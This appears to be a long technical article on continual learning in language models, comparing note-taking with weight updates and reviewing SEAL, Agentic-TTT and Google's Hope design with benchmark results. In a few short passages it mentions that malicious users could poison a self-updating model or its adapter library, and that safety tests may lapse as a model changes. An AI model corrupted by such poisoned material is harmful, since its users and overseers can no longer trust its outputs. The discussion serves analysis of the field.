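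The test's design weakens GEPA's collapse as evidence against notes. Each subject required a different answer format, and answers in the wrong format scored zero, so instructions written for biology may have put otherwise correct finance answers in the wrong format. The test also required GEPA to carry a single prompt from stage to stage. In practice, an agent could save its finance prompt in a file and load it for the next finance question. It would have to recognise which prompt to use, but that is easy when the subjects are this different.

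**Changed facts.** For this test, Harrington and colleagues compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. In each of three stages, they gave the weight-training methods 500 changed facts. They tested every method on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones, and counted an answer as correct if enough of its words matched the expected answer.

GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT learned the new facts poorly, and its score on unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 percentage points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a peak of 6.2 points in the second stage, and did so without sacrificing its score on unchanged ones. It therefore had the best balance between learning changed facts and retaining unchanged ones.

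These differences are less reliable than they look. With 50 questions, 1.6 points is less than the value of one question. GEPA also had an advantage because it selected prompts by their scores on a validation set that included changed facts.

One result changed in a cleaner version of the test, where SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts. Many Wikipedia edits had altered only the formatting, so the researchers kept only those that reflected real changes. They also gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT learned almost none of the changed facts but did no harm, while SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. SDFT's difficulty with new facts makes sense because it penalises the model for moving away from its previous version's answers. When a town elects a new mayor, for example, the previous version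 still gives the old name.

In a test of learning from noisy trends, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It started at about 50% accuracy and trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order, about 500 a year. With SDFT, accuracy rose to about 62% on future years but stayed near 50% on past years. With Cartridges, it stayed between 55 and 58% on both. With GEPA, ACE and GRPO, the model got worse at predicting future years.

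GRPO is weak because a share price can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the report, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning ended in "up". SDFT's 62% needs caution because it comes from only 50 test reports, all from the one future year left near the end of the sequence. That is 31 correct answers, and someone tossing a coin would get at least that many about 6% of the time.

**Chains of actions.** In a simulated Gmail account, an agent might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email, so each step depends on the one before. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model failed every chain longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it on successful attempts by larger models rather than on its own experience. It then completed 40% of three-step chains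 and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

The same experiments give some reason to doubt that longer windows are enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a window of a million tokens, completed 7% of the three-step Gmail chains without training. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 30% with a window about an eighth as long. Flash-Lite may be a weaker model, but if so, its longer window did not make up for the difference.

The experiments support the claim that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. But they are a poor basis for ranking the methods, as Harrington and colleagues acknowledge, because almost all the results come from one small model. A frontier model might write much better notes, and might also forget less when trained.

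### Full histories and tidy notes

Asawa and colleagues used stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and a measure designed to separate learning from existing ability. They run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every question. The normalised gain is

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r is the average reward and r_max is the highest reward the designers consider possible. A system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

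The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including fixing software, forecasting sales and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain, 25.4%, when it kept the whole history in its context window. It gained 18.2% with a notepad that it had to maintain itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% from the full history but only 8.6% from an ACE playbook, which cost more than three times as much to run. Mem0, which automatically extracts and retrieves memories, matched the full history with 20.2%. On this benchmark, then, keeping the full history worked better than some kinds of notes, but not all.

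The same way of taking notes can help with one job and hurt with another. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately and 340 when it had the full history, but only 115 with its notepad. On sales forecasts, however, the notepad produced the largest gain of any system.

Some failures came from agents reading too much into the latest result. In the sales task, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame and forecast flat sales for five years. A year later, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year. In a medical task, an agent had already seen relevant evidence from earlier studies but dismissed it as belonging to a different dataset. A longer context window would not have fixed either mistake.

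The first version of the benchmark did not test any method that updates weights, such as test-time training. Its sequences were also short, from 12 sales forecasts to 120 poker hands, which suits a system that keeps its full history in context. The results cannot show whether updating weights would work better than using context, or whether keeping the full history would still work best after a year of work. Asawa and colleagues hope that others will add weight-based methods.

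### What remains of catastrophic forgetting

The usual objection to updating weights is that new training destroys old abilities. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen says he thinks the field has overestimated this problem because it spent decades studying small networks. Large language models go through a series of very different training stages, from predicting web text to reinforcement learning, and they would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one.

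A short formula shows why size may help. When a network takes a small training step on a new task, the loss on an old task changes by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the size of the step, and each g is a gradient, the direction in which the loss on that task rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the step improves performance on both tasks. If they point in opposing directions, performance on the old task gets worse. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero and performance on the old task hardly changes. Lampinen cites findings that gradients for different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular in wider networks. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and this effect increases with model size. Even when performance on an old task collapses, much of the knowledge often remains in the network, and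 retraining the output layers can recover it.

Some evidence points the other way. Transformer mentions findings that larger language models may forget more, and Marek and colleagues found that replay could not protect old abilities in a small model that was near capacity. The argument from training stages is also limited, because developers choose the data for each stage, smooth the transitions and often penalise the model for drifting too far. Their success shows that a careful team can prevent catastrophic forgetting, but a stream of unsorted experience from users would be harder to manage.

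If Lampinen is broadly right, forgetting is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental barrier. It is harder to make earlier learning help with later tasks, and a method could pass every test of forgetting without making progress on this. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, yet they don't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as one might expect from all that practice.

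Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) go further in *To Retain or to Adapt?* and question whether a system should try to keep everything it has learned. Old knowledge gives a learner a head start on a new task, but it can also bias the learner towards answers that no longer apply. They derive a critical task duration beyond which the harm from conflicting old knowledge outweighs the head start. In their experiments with controlled drift, a method that learned from a limited window of recent tasks beat both a learner that retained everything and one that started afresh each time. This fits the example of the outdated price column, where the agent would do better to forget its note.

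Lampinen sees a possible compromise between notes and weights. An agent could write notes as it works, retrieve them when needed, and later train on the ones that prove useful. The training would teach the model to give the same answers without a note as with it. Lampinen is unsure whether this would be enough, or whether systems need to remove the sharp division between context and weights. Hope, a network whose parts learn at different speeds, is an attempt to remove that division.

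### The cost of personal weights

A company can run a frozen model cheaply because many users share the same weights, and its chips can process their requests together. Different notes for each user don't interfere with this, since notes are just part of the input. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that different weights for each user would interfere, and the company would also have to store and track every version. The post therefore predicts that updates many users can share will come first, followed by custom models for large businesses that can afford them.

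Notes are also easier to correct. Someone who finds the outdated rule about prices can delete one line, but a bad weight update may affect unrelated behaviour and leave no readable trace. Malicious users could corrupt a model that learns from everyone. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests done before release may no longer apply to a model that keeps changing.

Notes change the text a model reads and last until someone edits or deletes them. Weight updates change the model itself and last until further training overwrites them or engineers restore an older version. Both can use the same feedback, so neither helps when nobody will know for years whether a decision was right. Notes take up space in the context window and can become outdated, while weight updates cost more to make and serve and are harder to inspect.

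Neither notes nor weight updates yet pass the test for a next step. Notes are largely an extension of present methods, and the best-performing version in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark was a plain history. Weight updates could offer something new, but the evidence for this comes from small models. The missing experiment would compare training, notes and full history at equal cost, using one frontier model and a year's worth of related work.

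### Douglas's forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The public evidence up to October does not support his prediction.

The newest test is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 tasks based on professional jobs. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. All the agents had frozen weights but could keep notes and other files between tasks. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. It received detailed feedback after a failure and had one chance to revise its work.

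The 47.7% figure understates how well the agent did, because failing one level also counts as failing every level above it. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each level it attempted would get about the same score and complete all five levels in about 25% of the tasks. The results therefore show no sign that the agent improved from level to level, although later levels may be harder, which could hide some learning. The exam's results also include no comparison with agents that start each level without their earlier experience, so it is hard to say how much the tested agents learned.

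Douglas did not define "satisfying" in the forecast, and Anthropic may have results it has not published. Some companies, including Cursor, already retrain deployed models on users' reactions, which could count as satisfying on a generous reading. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a stricter standard. He thinks a system should collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn without overwriting what it knew. In Harrington and colleagues' experiments, people still chose the data, the order of the stages and when to make each update.

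## Models that choose their own weight updates in SEAL and Agentic-TTT

SEAL and Agentic-TTT let a model make some of the decisions about its own training. In SEAL, from MIT, a language model writes its own training material. In Agentic-TTT, from the National University of Singapore, a model decides whether a query justifies training, and the system stores the resulting adapters for later queries.

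### Writing study material

A model learns little from training on a short, unaltered text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on questions about Wikipedia passages that it could not see while answering. The model scored 32.7% with no training and 33.5% after training on the passage.

SEAL therefore has the model first write a "self-edit", which in this test is a list of things that follow from the passage. For example, an invented passage might read, "Ada Finch built the Harrow lighthouse in 1854, and it was the first on that coast to burn paraffin." One self-edit might explain that lighthouses guide ships and paraffin is a fuel. Another might state that the builder of the Harrow lighthouse was Ada Finch, that the lighthouse dates from 1854, and that older lighthouses on that coast burned other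 fuels.

The inner loop tests each self-edit. The program trains an adapter on the self-edit and the passage, then asks the model questions without showing it the passage. The training step is

θ′ = Train(θ, SE)

where θ stands for the model's current weights, SE for the self-edit, and θ′ for the weights with the trained adapter. In the example, the second self-edit should lead to more correct answers, because it restates the facts in forms that questions are likely to use.

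The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the program tests each one three times. The self-edit that leads to the best answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The program then trains the model to make the 50 rewarded self-edits more probable, and repeats the process once with new passages. It cannot reuse old test results, because a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one. Zweiger and colleagues also tried more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, but found them unstable.

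### How much the model remembered

The main results cover 974 questions about 200 passages. The model either learned each passage separately, always starting from the same weights, or trained on all 200 together.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications written by the model before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
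| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications written by the model after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL beat material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by only about seven questions in the first test but by about 43 in the second.

The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the reinforcement learning. When Zweiger and colleagues asked for "a long list of implications" instead of "a list", the model scored 49.3% without reinforcement learning. Adding that word improved the score more than reinforcement learning did with the original prompt. Reinforcement learning helped with all five prompts they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points. The best result, 55.6%, came from asking the model to rewrite the passage in several ways and then applying reinforcement learning.

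Even that score is low compared with the 91.4% that *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports for Qwen2.5-7B when it can see the passages. By the paper's figures, all 200 passages total about 30,000 tokens, which fits easily into a current context window. For a collection this small, it is better to keep the text than to train on it.

### A rerun and a simpler rival

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, reran SEAL on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. When the model listed implications, its accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4% over four rounds of reinforcement learning. When it rewrote the passage, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 40.7%, whereas Zweiger and colleagues had seen an increase with the same prompt. Cheong and colleagues did not replicate SEAL exactly, since they left the original passage out of the training material and kept two winning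 self-edits per passage instead of one. But their result shows that the outer loop can lower accuracy from a good starting point.

They also let the model invent its own instructions for writing the material and choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In one version, the model saw a record of the best and worst instructions so far, which began with four human-written examples. It first chose a learning rate so high that training badly damaged it, and accuracy was 4.4%. Accuracy reached 45.1% two rounds later, then declined. Without the record, the model drifted towards metaphors and paradoxes, and accuracy stayed below 29%. Neither version matched the 50.3% reached with the human-written rewriting prompt before any reinforcement learning.

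The model also stopped exploring. With the record, the five sets of instructions it proposed each round became almost identical. Training on the winning sets makes similar ones more likely, so there is less variety to choose from in the next round.

Tang and colleagues found the same problem in SEAL's study material. Repetitive text compresses well, and SEAL's text compressed about 19-fold, compared with about fourfold for text from their own method, SPA. SPA has no outer loop and uses seven fixed prompts to have the model produce such things as a mind map, a case study or a discussion between two readers.

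SEAL did better than SPA when each method produced only a little study material, but SPA overtook it as the amount grew. At 120 million tokens, SPA scored 91.3%, SEAL scored 74.2%, and simply prompting for questions and answers scored 89.6%. Training on the material had finally almost matched giving the model the passage to read, but it took about 600,000 tokens of material for each passage of roughly 150 tokens. With that much compute, a varied set of prompts works better than SEAL's outer loop.

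### Choosing the settings for a puzzle

Zweiger and colleagues also used SEAL to choose the settings for test-time training on ARC puzzles. Here the model writes a self-edit that specifies which of four kinds of extra practice puzzle to include, which tokens count towards the loss, how large the updates should be, and how many passes to make.

A model with 1 billion weights practised on 11 puzzles using reinforcement learning, then proposed five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before this practice. Without test-time training, the model solved none of the puzzles.

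The test was much easier than ARC as a whole because the researchers had picked puzzles that the small model could solve with the best settings people had found. Those settings therefore scored 100%. The researchers also point out that one set of settings works for all the puzzles. So the model may have learned good default settings without learning to adjust them to each puzzle.

### Time, feedback and forgetting

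Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the program must train a model and then test it on questions to compute one reward. A round on the Wikipedia passages needs 750 such tests, which take about six hours on two NVIDIA H100 chips. Once the outer loop is finished, a new passage needs only a self-edit and a short training run.

The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which most documents lack. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the text is still in its context. That might work, but a model that omits a fact from its study material may well omit it from its questions too.

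SEAL does not solve catastrophic forgetting. When the model learned eight passages in a row and kept every update, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The reward depends only on the current passage, so the outer loop does not discourage forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that can accept, scale down or reject each update. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) includes retention of earlier passages in the reward. With this reward, the model learned to concentrate its updates in a few layers.

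### Deciding whether to train

SEAL trains on whatever it receives, which can make its answers worse. Lu and Kankanhalli applied it to every query in a mixed set and scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. SEAL raised the average score by 0.427 on questions about passages but lowered it by 0.368 on mathematics, from 10 correct answers out of 19 to about 3. A mathematics problem contains few facts worth memorising, and training on its implications probably made the model worse at solving it.

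Agentic-TTT trains a model to choose among four actions. The model can answer the query immediately, add the query and any accompanying text or examples to a pool of similar material, train an adapter on a pool, or load an adapter it trained earlier. For each query, it can take up to six actions and complete at most one training run.

The model can choose from five training methods, including SEAL. One works only if the query contains solved examples. Another, TTRL, needs at least 16 similar queries, because it learns from the model's most common answers to them. If a user supplies a technical manual, the model could save it, train an adapter on it with SEAL, and load that adapter for any question about the manual.

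### A reward for training only when it pays

The reward compares each outcome with what the frozen model would have achieved by answering directly:

R = (U − U₀) − λ · (C − C₀)

U is the score of the answer, and C is the compute used to produce it. U₀ and C₀ are the same quantities for the frozen model, and λ sets how much the extra compute matters. In the main experiment, each successful training run lowers the reward by 0.1 points.

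If the frozen model would get a puzzle wrong, U₀ = 0. Training an adapter then gives R = (1 − 0) − 0.1 = 0.9 if the new answer is correct, and R = −0.1 if it is still wrong. If the frozen model would have been right, training gives −0.1 at best, and −1.1 if the adapter makes the answer wrong. Over many queries, training gives a positive average reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Loading a stored adapter avoids the 0.1 penalty, so a correct answer that the frozen model would have missed earns the full 1. A further small penalty discourages invalid actions, such as loading an adapter that doesn't exist.

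In a separate experiment, the penalty depended on the training method and equalled λ · log₁₀(1 + c), where c is the method's compute as a multiple of that needed for one direct answer. For a method that uses as much compute as 999 direct answers, the penalty is 0.3 with λ = 0.1 but 1.2 with λ = 0.4, which is more than the maximum reward for a single correct answer. As λ rose from 0 to 0.4, the share of queries that the model answered directly went from 11.8% to 39.8%, and the compute used for training fell by 35.5%. Moderate values of λ cut this compute by about 30% and gave higher average scores than λ = 0, which suggests that the model had been training too often when there was no penalty.

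The model first learned to make these decisions by imitation. The researchers gave it hints about which action to take and why, kept the responses in which it chose that action, and trained it on those responses with the hints removed. They then used reinforcement learning, with a form of GRPO that made eight attempts at each query from the same starting point.

### Results on 176 queries

The test began with an empty library and presented 176 new queries in sequence. The reference in the last column followed sequences of actions that the researchers had found by testing the training methods beforehand. Nobody could deploy this reference, because it depends on knowing in advance what works for these queries. It is a useful benchmark for the decisions but not a strict upper limit. Except in the last row, the first column of scores shows the frozen model's average and the other columns show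 changes from it.

| Type of query | Frozen model | SEAL on every query | Agentic-TTT | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.526 | −0.368 | +0.175 | +0.281 |
| Programming | 0.250 | −0.236 | +0.167 | +0.403 |
| General reasoning | 0.167 | −0.028 | +0.208 | +0.472 |
| Grid puzzles | 0.000 | +0.048 | +0.381 | +0.357 |
| Logic games | 0.367 | 0.000 | +0.367 | +0.300 |
| Medicine | 0.400 | +0.022 | +0.200 | +0.333 |
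| Short passages | 0.040 | +0.427 | +0.347 | +0.453 |
| Whole books | 0.100 | +0.100 | +0.133 | +0.767 |
| **Overall score** | **0.256** | **0.248** | **0.510** | **0.650** |

Agentic-TTT nearly doubled the overall score of Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the improvement came from training the model to make these decisions. The model scored 0.271 when the actions were only described in a prompt, 0.375 after imitation learning, and 0.510 after reinforcement learning. Across three runs, Agentic-TTT corrected 141 of the frozen model's wrong answers and gave wrong answers to 7 questions the frozen model had answered correctly. It used stored adapters for 100 answers, correcting 61 wrong ones and making one right answer wrong.

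The model still made some poor choices. On questions about whole books, TLM, a method that trains directly on the text, gained 0.767 when the researchers used it every time. Agentic-TTT could choose TLM but gained only 0.133. There were just ten such questions, but the gap is too large to ignore. On short passages, always using SEAL also did better than the trained model.

### How far the gains would carry over

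About 65% of the queries in the full dataset had benefited from training in earlier trials, because the researchers had favored such queries when selecting them. Most of the mathematics questions, for example, came from a set of 500 problems, only 35 (7%) of which met Lu and Kankanhalli's standard for a large benefit from PoT, a method that repeatedly drafts solutions, checks them and trains on the results.

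If only 7% of all queries benefited and Agentic-TTT exploited the same proportion of them, its overall gain would fall from 0.254 to about 0.03. This estimate is rough because the 7% figure covers only one subject and one training method. But at that rate, training on every query would reduce reward overall, and the ability to skip training on most queries would matter more than any training method.

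The passage and book questions also favour training because the model is not allowed to see the text again when it answers. It therefore cannot use notes, and the frozen model scores close to zero. Lu and Kankanhalli did not compare Agentic-TTT with a system that keeps the documents and looks them up.

The gains did carry over to other small models. Agentic-TTT raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B, which has twice as many weights as the 7-billion-weight model, from 0.432 to 0.621. The smaller model gained more, but it also had more wrong answers to correct, and each model's net gain equals about a third of its initial wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, the net gain was about a fifth. Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B each got worse at two of the eight types of query. Qwen2.5-14B's score on medicine, for instance, fell by 0.078. Describing the actions in a prompt, without training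 the model to use them, lowered Qwen2.5-14B's overall score by 0.136.

Neither system has results on a frontier model. Lu and Kankanhalli say they lacked the necessary access to weights and computing power. They also say a useful test would need much harder questions, at the limit of what such a model can do.

### Separate adapters instead of one changing model

Agentic-TTT never changes the weights of its main model. Each pool has its own adapter, so training on one subject cannot damage what the model learned about another, and an engineer can remove a faulty adapter without affecting the rest. When the program updates a pool's adapter, it mixes in up to eight older samples to limit forgetting within the pool.

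However, the main model never integrates what the adapters contain. Agentic-TTT can use only one adapter at a time. If it learned about a company's products in one adapter and export tax rules in another, it could not combine them to answer a question that needs both. Each new adapter also starts from the same frozen model, so earlier learning does not help with later subjects. Andrew Lampinen considers this lack of transfer a harder problem than forgetting.

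*LoRAWeaver* (2026) describes a system that selects several stored adapters for each query and combines them. To select them, it estimates how every adapter would respond at every point where it attaches to the model. In a 7-billion-weight Llama model with 64 such points, a library of 1,000 adapters would need 64,000 estimates per query. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) warns that the computation needed to choose adapters by their weights grows in proportion to the size of the library, and proposes identifying the type of task first. Agentic-TTT uses a text search that takes less computation and shows the model the eight most relevant pools, but the model then has to evaluate them from brief descriptions.

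Combining adapters from different sources is also less reliable than it sounds. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) finds that methods for merging publicly available adapters run into several problems with realistic, mixed collections, and that poor documentation makes it hard to choose among them. An adapter also normally works only with the base model it was made for, so a company that switched models would normally have to rebuild its adapter library. *GRAFT* (2026) presents a bridge that lets some adapters work with a different base model.

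An adapter library also needs pruning, but none of Agentic-TTT's four actions deletes an adapter. TTRL can train an adapter on a popular wrong answer, and a malicious user could put false material into a pool. Removing a bad adapter repairs the system but does not undo the harm it has already caused. Lu and Kankanhalli leave detecting poisoned adapters to future work.

### What people still decide

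These systems come closer than most to learning that lasts, but neither passes the test for a next step. SEAL does worse than fixed prompts when compute is plentiful, and worse than keeping the text in the context window when it fits. Agentic-TTT is more promising because it shows that a small model can learn when to train. The evidence would be much stronger if, on ordinary work, a frontier model with Agentic-TTT beat the same model with good notes.

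People also still design most of the learning. In Agentic-TTT, they supplied the five training methods, most of the settings, and the correct answers that the model used to learn how to make its decisions. After deployment, the model usually has no correct answers to learn from and has to rely on what worked for similar queries during its training.

The reward also covers only one query at a time, so the model gets no reward for adding a question to a pool, even if doing so later makes a useful adapter possible. The model learned to collect material mainly by imitating the researchers' examples. To learn this on its own, it would need to be rewarded for decisions that lead to a correct answer many queries later, which Lu and Kankanhalli have not yet tried.

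## Hope, a network whose parts learn at different speeds

SEAL and Agentic-TTT keep the usual network and control when it is trained and on what. Hope, an experimental design from Google Research, builds the training into the network itself. Some parts change every few tokens as the network processes text, and others only after hundreds or thousands. Small versions of Hope predict text better than ordinary models of the same size, and a pretrained model adapted to the design learned two new languages in a row with little loss. But Hope is worse than ordinary models at looking up exact details, and no independent group seems to have replicated the results.

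### Two extremes of speed

Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention and feedforward layers. Attention layers compare each new token with earlier ones in the context window, so the material they work from changes with every token. Feedforward layers store much of what the model learned in pretraining, and their weights don't change while the model is in use. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) treat these as the two extremes of update speed, with nothing in between. They compare the result to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people remember their distant past and the immediate present but can't form new long-term memories.

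Their proposal starts from the fact that training procedures have memories too. Many use momentum, which adds up recent gradients and moves the weights by the total:

m_new = m + η · g

W_new = W − m_new

Here g is the gradient for the current example, η the step size and W the weights. The running total m is a compressed record of past gradients, so ordinary training already has one learning process nested inside another. If training resumes later without m, this record is lost, which may make new abilities harder to learn.

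Behrouz and colleagues extend this view to the whole system. Attention learns from the context window, the weights learn from the pretraining text, and momentum learns from gradients, each at its own rate. Pretraining is then a kind of in-context learning with a very large context. Much of this redescribes familiar parts, but it suggests that a designer could build a network with more than two learning speeds.

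That idea is not entirely new. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, connects Nested Learning to older networks that combined fast-changing and slow-changing weights. Bing Liu, the textbook author, told the news site Transformer that the idea was already around.

The design also draws on neuroscience. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex absorbs them gradually. Behrouz and colleagues also point to brain waves, which range from about 0.5 to 150 cycles a second. These comparisons are a reason to try several speeds but not evidence that Hope works. Brain waves differ from Hope's update rates because their frequency is the rhythm of neurons' activity, not how often connections change.

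### A memory that changes while it reads

The first part of Hope comes from *Titans* (2025), an earlier Google design with a small memory network that updates its own weights during use. The memory learns to return a value v when it receives a key k, both of which are lists of numbers computed from the current token. In simplified form, the update is

M_new = α · M − η · (M·k − v) · kᵀ

M is the memory, and M·k is what it currently returns for the key k. The difference between M·k and v is the error, or "surprise", and a large surprise causes a large change. The step size η controls how far the memory moves towards the new value v, and an α below 1 makes older contents fade. If k has length 1 and α is 1, a step size of 1 makes the memory return exactly v the next time it receives k, and a step size of 0.5 moves its output halfway to v.

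In the standard version of such a memory, fixed weights turn each token into k, v, η and α. In Hope, these quantities come from other small memories, which also update as the model reads. Each of these memories generates its own training target. The text can therefore change how quickly Hope learns as well as what it stores. This self-modification is limited, because it changes the numbers in the update rule but not the rule's form.

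A memory like this can handle very long inputs, and Titans reportedly scaled beyond two million tokens. But *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, notes that once the memory is cleared, typically nothing it learned carries over to a new context. Hope adds blocks that learn more slowly to keep knowledge for longer.

### Three blocks and one fact

The memory's output passes through a chain of feedforward blocks. Each block has a stretch length C and changes only when the number of tokens read is a multiple of C:

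θ_new = θ − Σ η_t · g_t

θ stands for the block's weights, and the sum covers the last C tokens. At every other token, θ stays as it was.

Suppose three blocks have stretch lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, and the model reads at token 1,234 that a spare key is in a blue tin. Suppose also that each later update preserves 90% of a block's trace of this fact, though the real proportion would vary with the text.

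| Block | First update that includes the fact | Further updates by token 5,000 | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 tokens | Token 1,240 | 376 | Practically none |
| Every 100 tokens | Token 1,300 | 37 | 2% |
| Every 1,000 tokens | Token 2,000 | 3 | 73% |

Only the slowest block is likely to still hold the fact after 5,000 tokens, and even that is uncertain. Its update at token 2,000 combines the errors from 1,000 tokens, of which perhaps ten came from the sentence about the key, so the block may barely have recorded the fact. Its later updates also draw on 1,000 tokens each, so they could easily erase more than 10%.

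Behrouz and colleagues argue that knowledge lost from one block can survive in another and later return, because training links the blocks' starting values. This makes forgetting less likely but does not prevent it. In the example, all three blocks change at once at tokens 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, and the group later wrote that catastrophic forgetting can occur at such moments.

The update intervals in the experiments are also much shorter than the timescales of human experience. In one setting that Behrouz and colleagues recommend for efficiency, the slowest block appears to update every 2,000 tokens. If an employee's first six months amount to 5.3 million tokens, as estimated earlier, that block would update about 2,700 times in that period. Preserving something from the first week would require much slower blocks, which would take correspondingly longer to learn it.

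### Better prediction, weaker recall

Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and competing models from scratch at two sizes. With 760 million weights and 30 billion tokens of training text, Hope averaged 52.3% on eight tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning, while Titans scored 51.7% and a transformer 50.1%. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, Hope scored 58.0%, Titans 56.8% and the transformer 53.4%. Hope's lead over the transformer grew from 2.2 to 4.6 points, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

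The several speeds contributed only part of this lead. Average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.3% when Behrouz and colleagues removed the chain of blocks, and to 55.1% when they held fixed the part that produces the values v. The self-modifying memory therefore seems to matter more than the several speeds on these short tests, which don't require a model to remember anything for long.

Hope also scored 100% on tests that require a network to track a changing state, such as whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The transformer scored 46.4% on one set of these strings and 0% on another. An LSTM, a design from 1997, also scored 100%, but unlike Hope, it cannot process the tokens of a training text in parallel. A reasoning model could probably avoid the transformer's problem by writing down the count as it goes.

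Recall over long texts tests memory more directly. In "needle in a haystack" tests, the model must find particular items in a long, mostly irrelevant text. The table gives percentage accuracy on texts of 16,000 tokens. Hope-Attention is a variant that replaces the self-modifying memory with ordinary attention but keeps the blocks that learn at different speeds.

| Item to find | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope-Attention |
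|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass-key | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 94.4 |
| A long random identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| One entry among many similar keys | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 60.8 |
| Answers to several queries | 29.8 | 9.4 | 14.2 | 30.6 |
| Several values for one key | 21.5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 24.8 |

Hope usually beat Titans, but the transformer beat Hope on everything except the pass-key. This is to be expected, since attention keeps an entry for every token while Hope has to compress the text. Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), describes Hope's memory management as superior, but its chart for these tests leaves out the transformer and compares Hope only with Titans and two other designs that compress the text.

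Hope-Attention and the transformer scored nearly the same. Across all the tests and three text lengths, Hope-Attention scored higher in 11 comparisons, lower in 6 and the same in one. Outside the pass-key test, no gap exceeded 3.3 points. So extra learning speeds did little for recall when attention was already available.

Compression may help more with extremely long texts. On BABILong, a benchmark of questions about facts scattered through a long document, Hope maintained its performance up to 10 million tokens, while Titans declined quickly after one million. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. But Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned Hope for this benchmark and had not fine-tuned the GPT models. They say small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning.

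### Learning two languages in a row

To test continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues adapted existing Llama 3 models, the larger of which has 8 billion weights. They assigned the feedforward blocks different update rates and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. A company could therefore try the design without repeating its whole pretraining run.

In one test, the models sorted short texts into categories, such as 77 kinds of request from bank customers, which arrived in groups. The adapted models were more accurate than ordinary Llama models with the same extra training. They also beat EWC, which protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and InCA, which relies on a separate learner outside the language model.

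The most relevant experiment used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material. A model learned each language in its context and then translated phrases into English. When an ordinary model learned both in sequence, its performance fell almost to its level from pretraining alone. Hope with three added levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's results from learning each language separately, and versions with fewer levels did worse. This is good evidence that learning at several speeds can reduce interference between tasks, at least for two tasks in a row.

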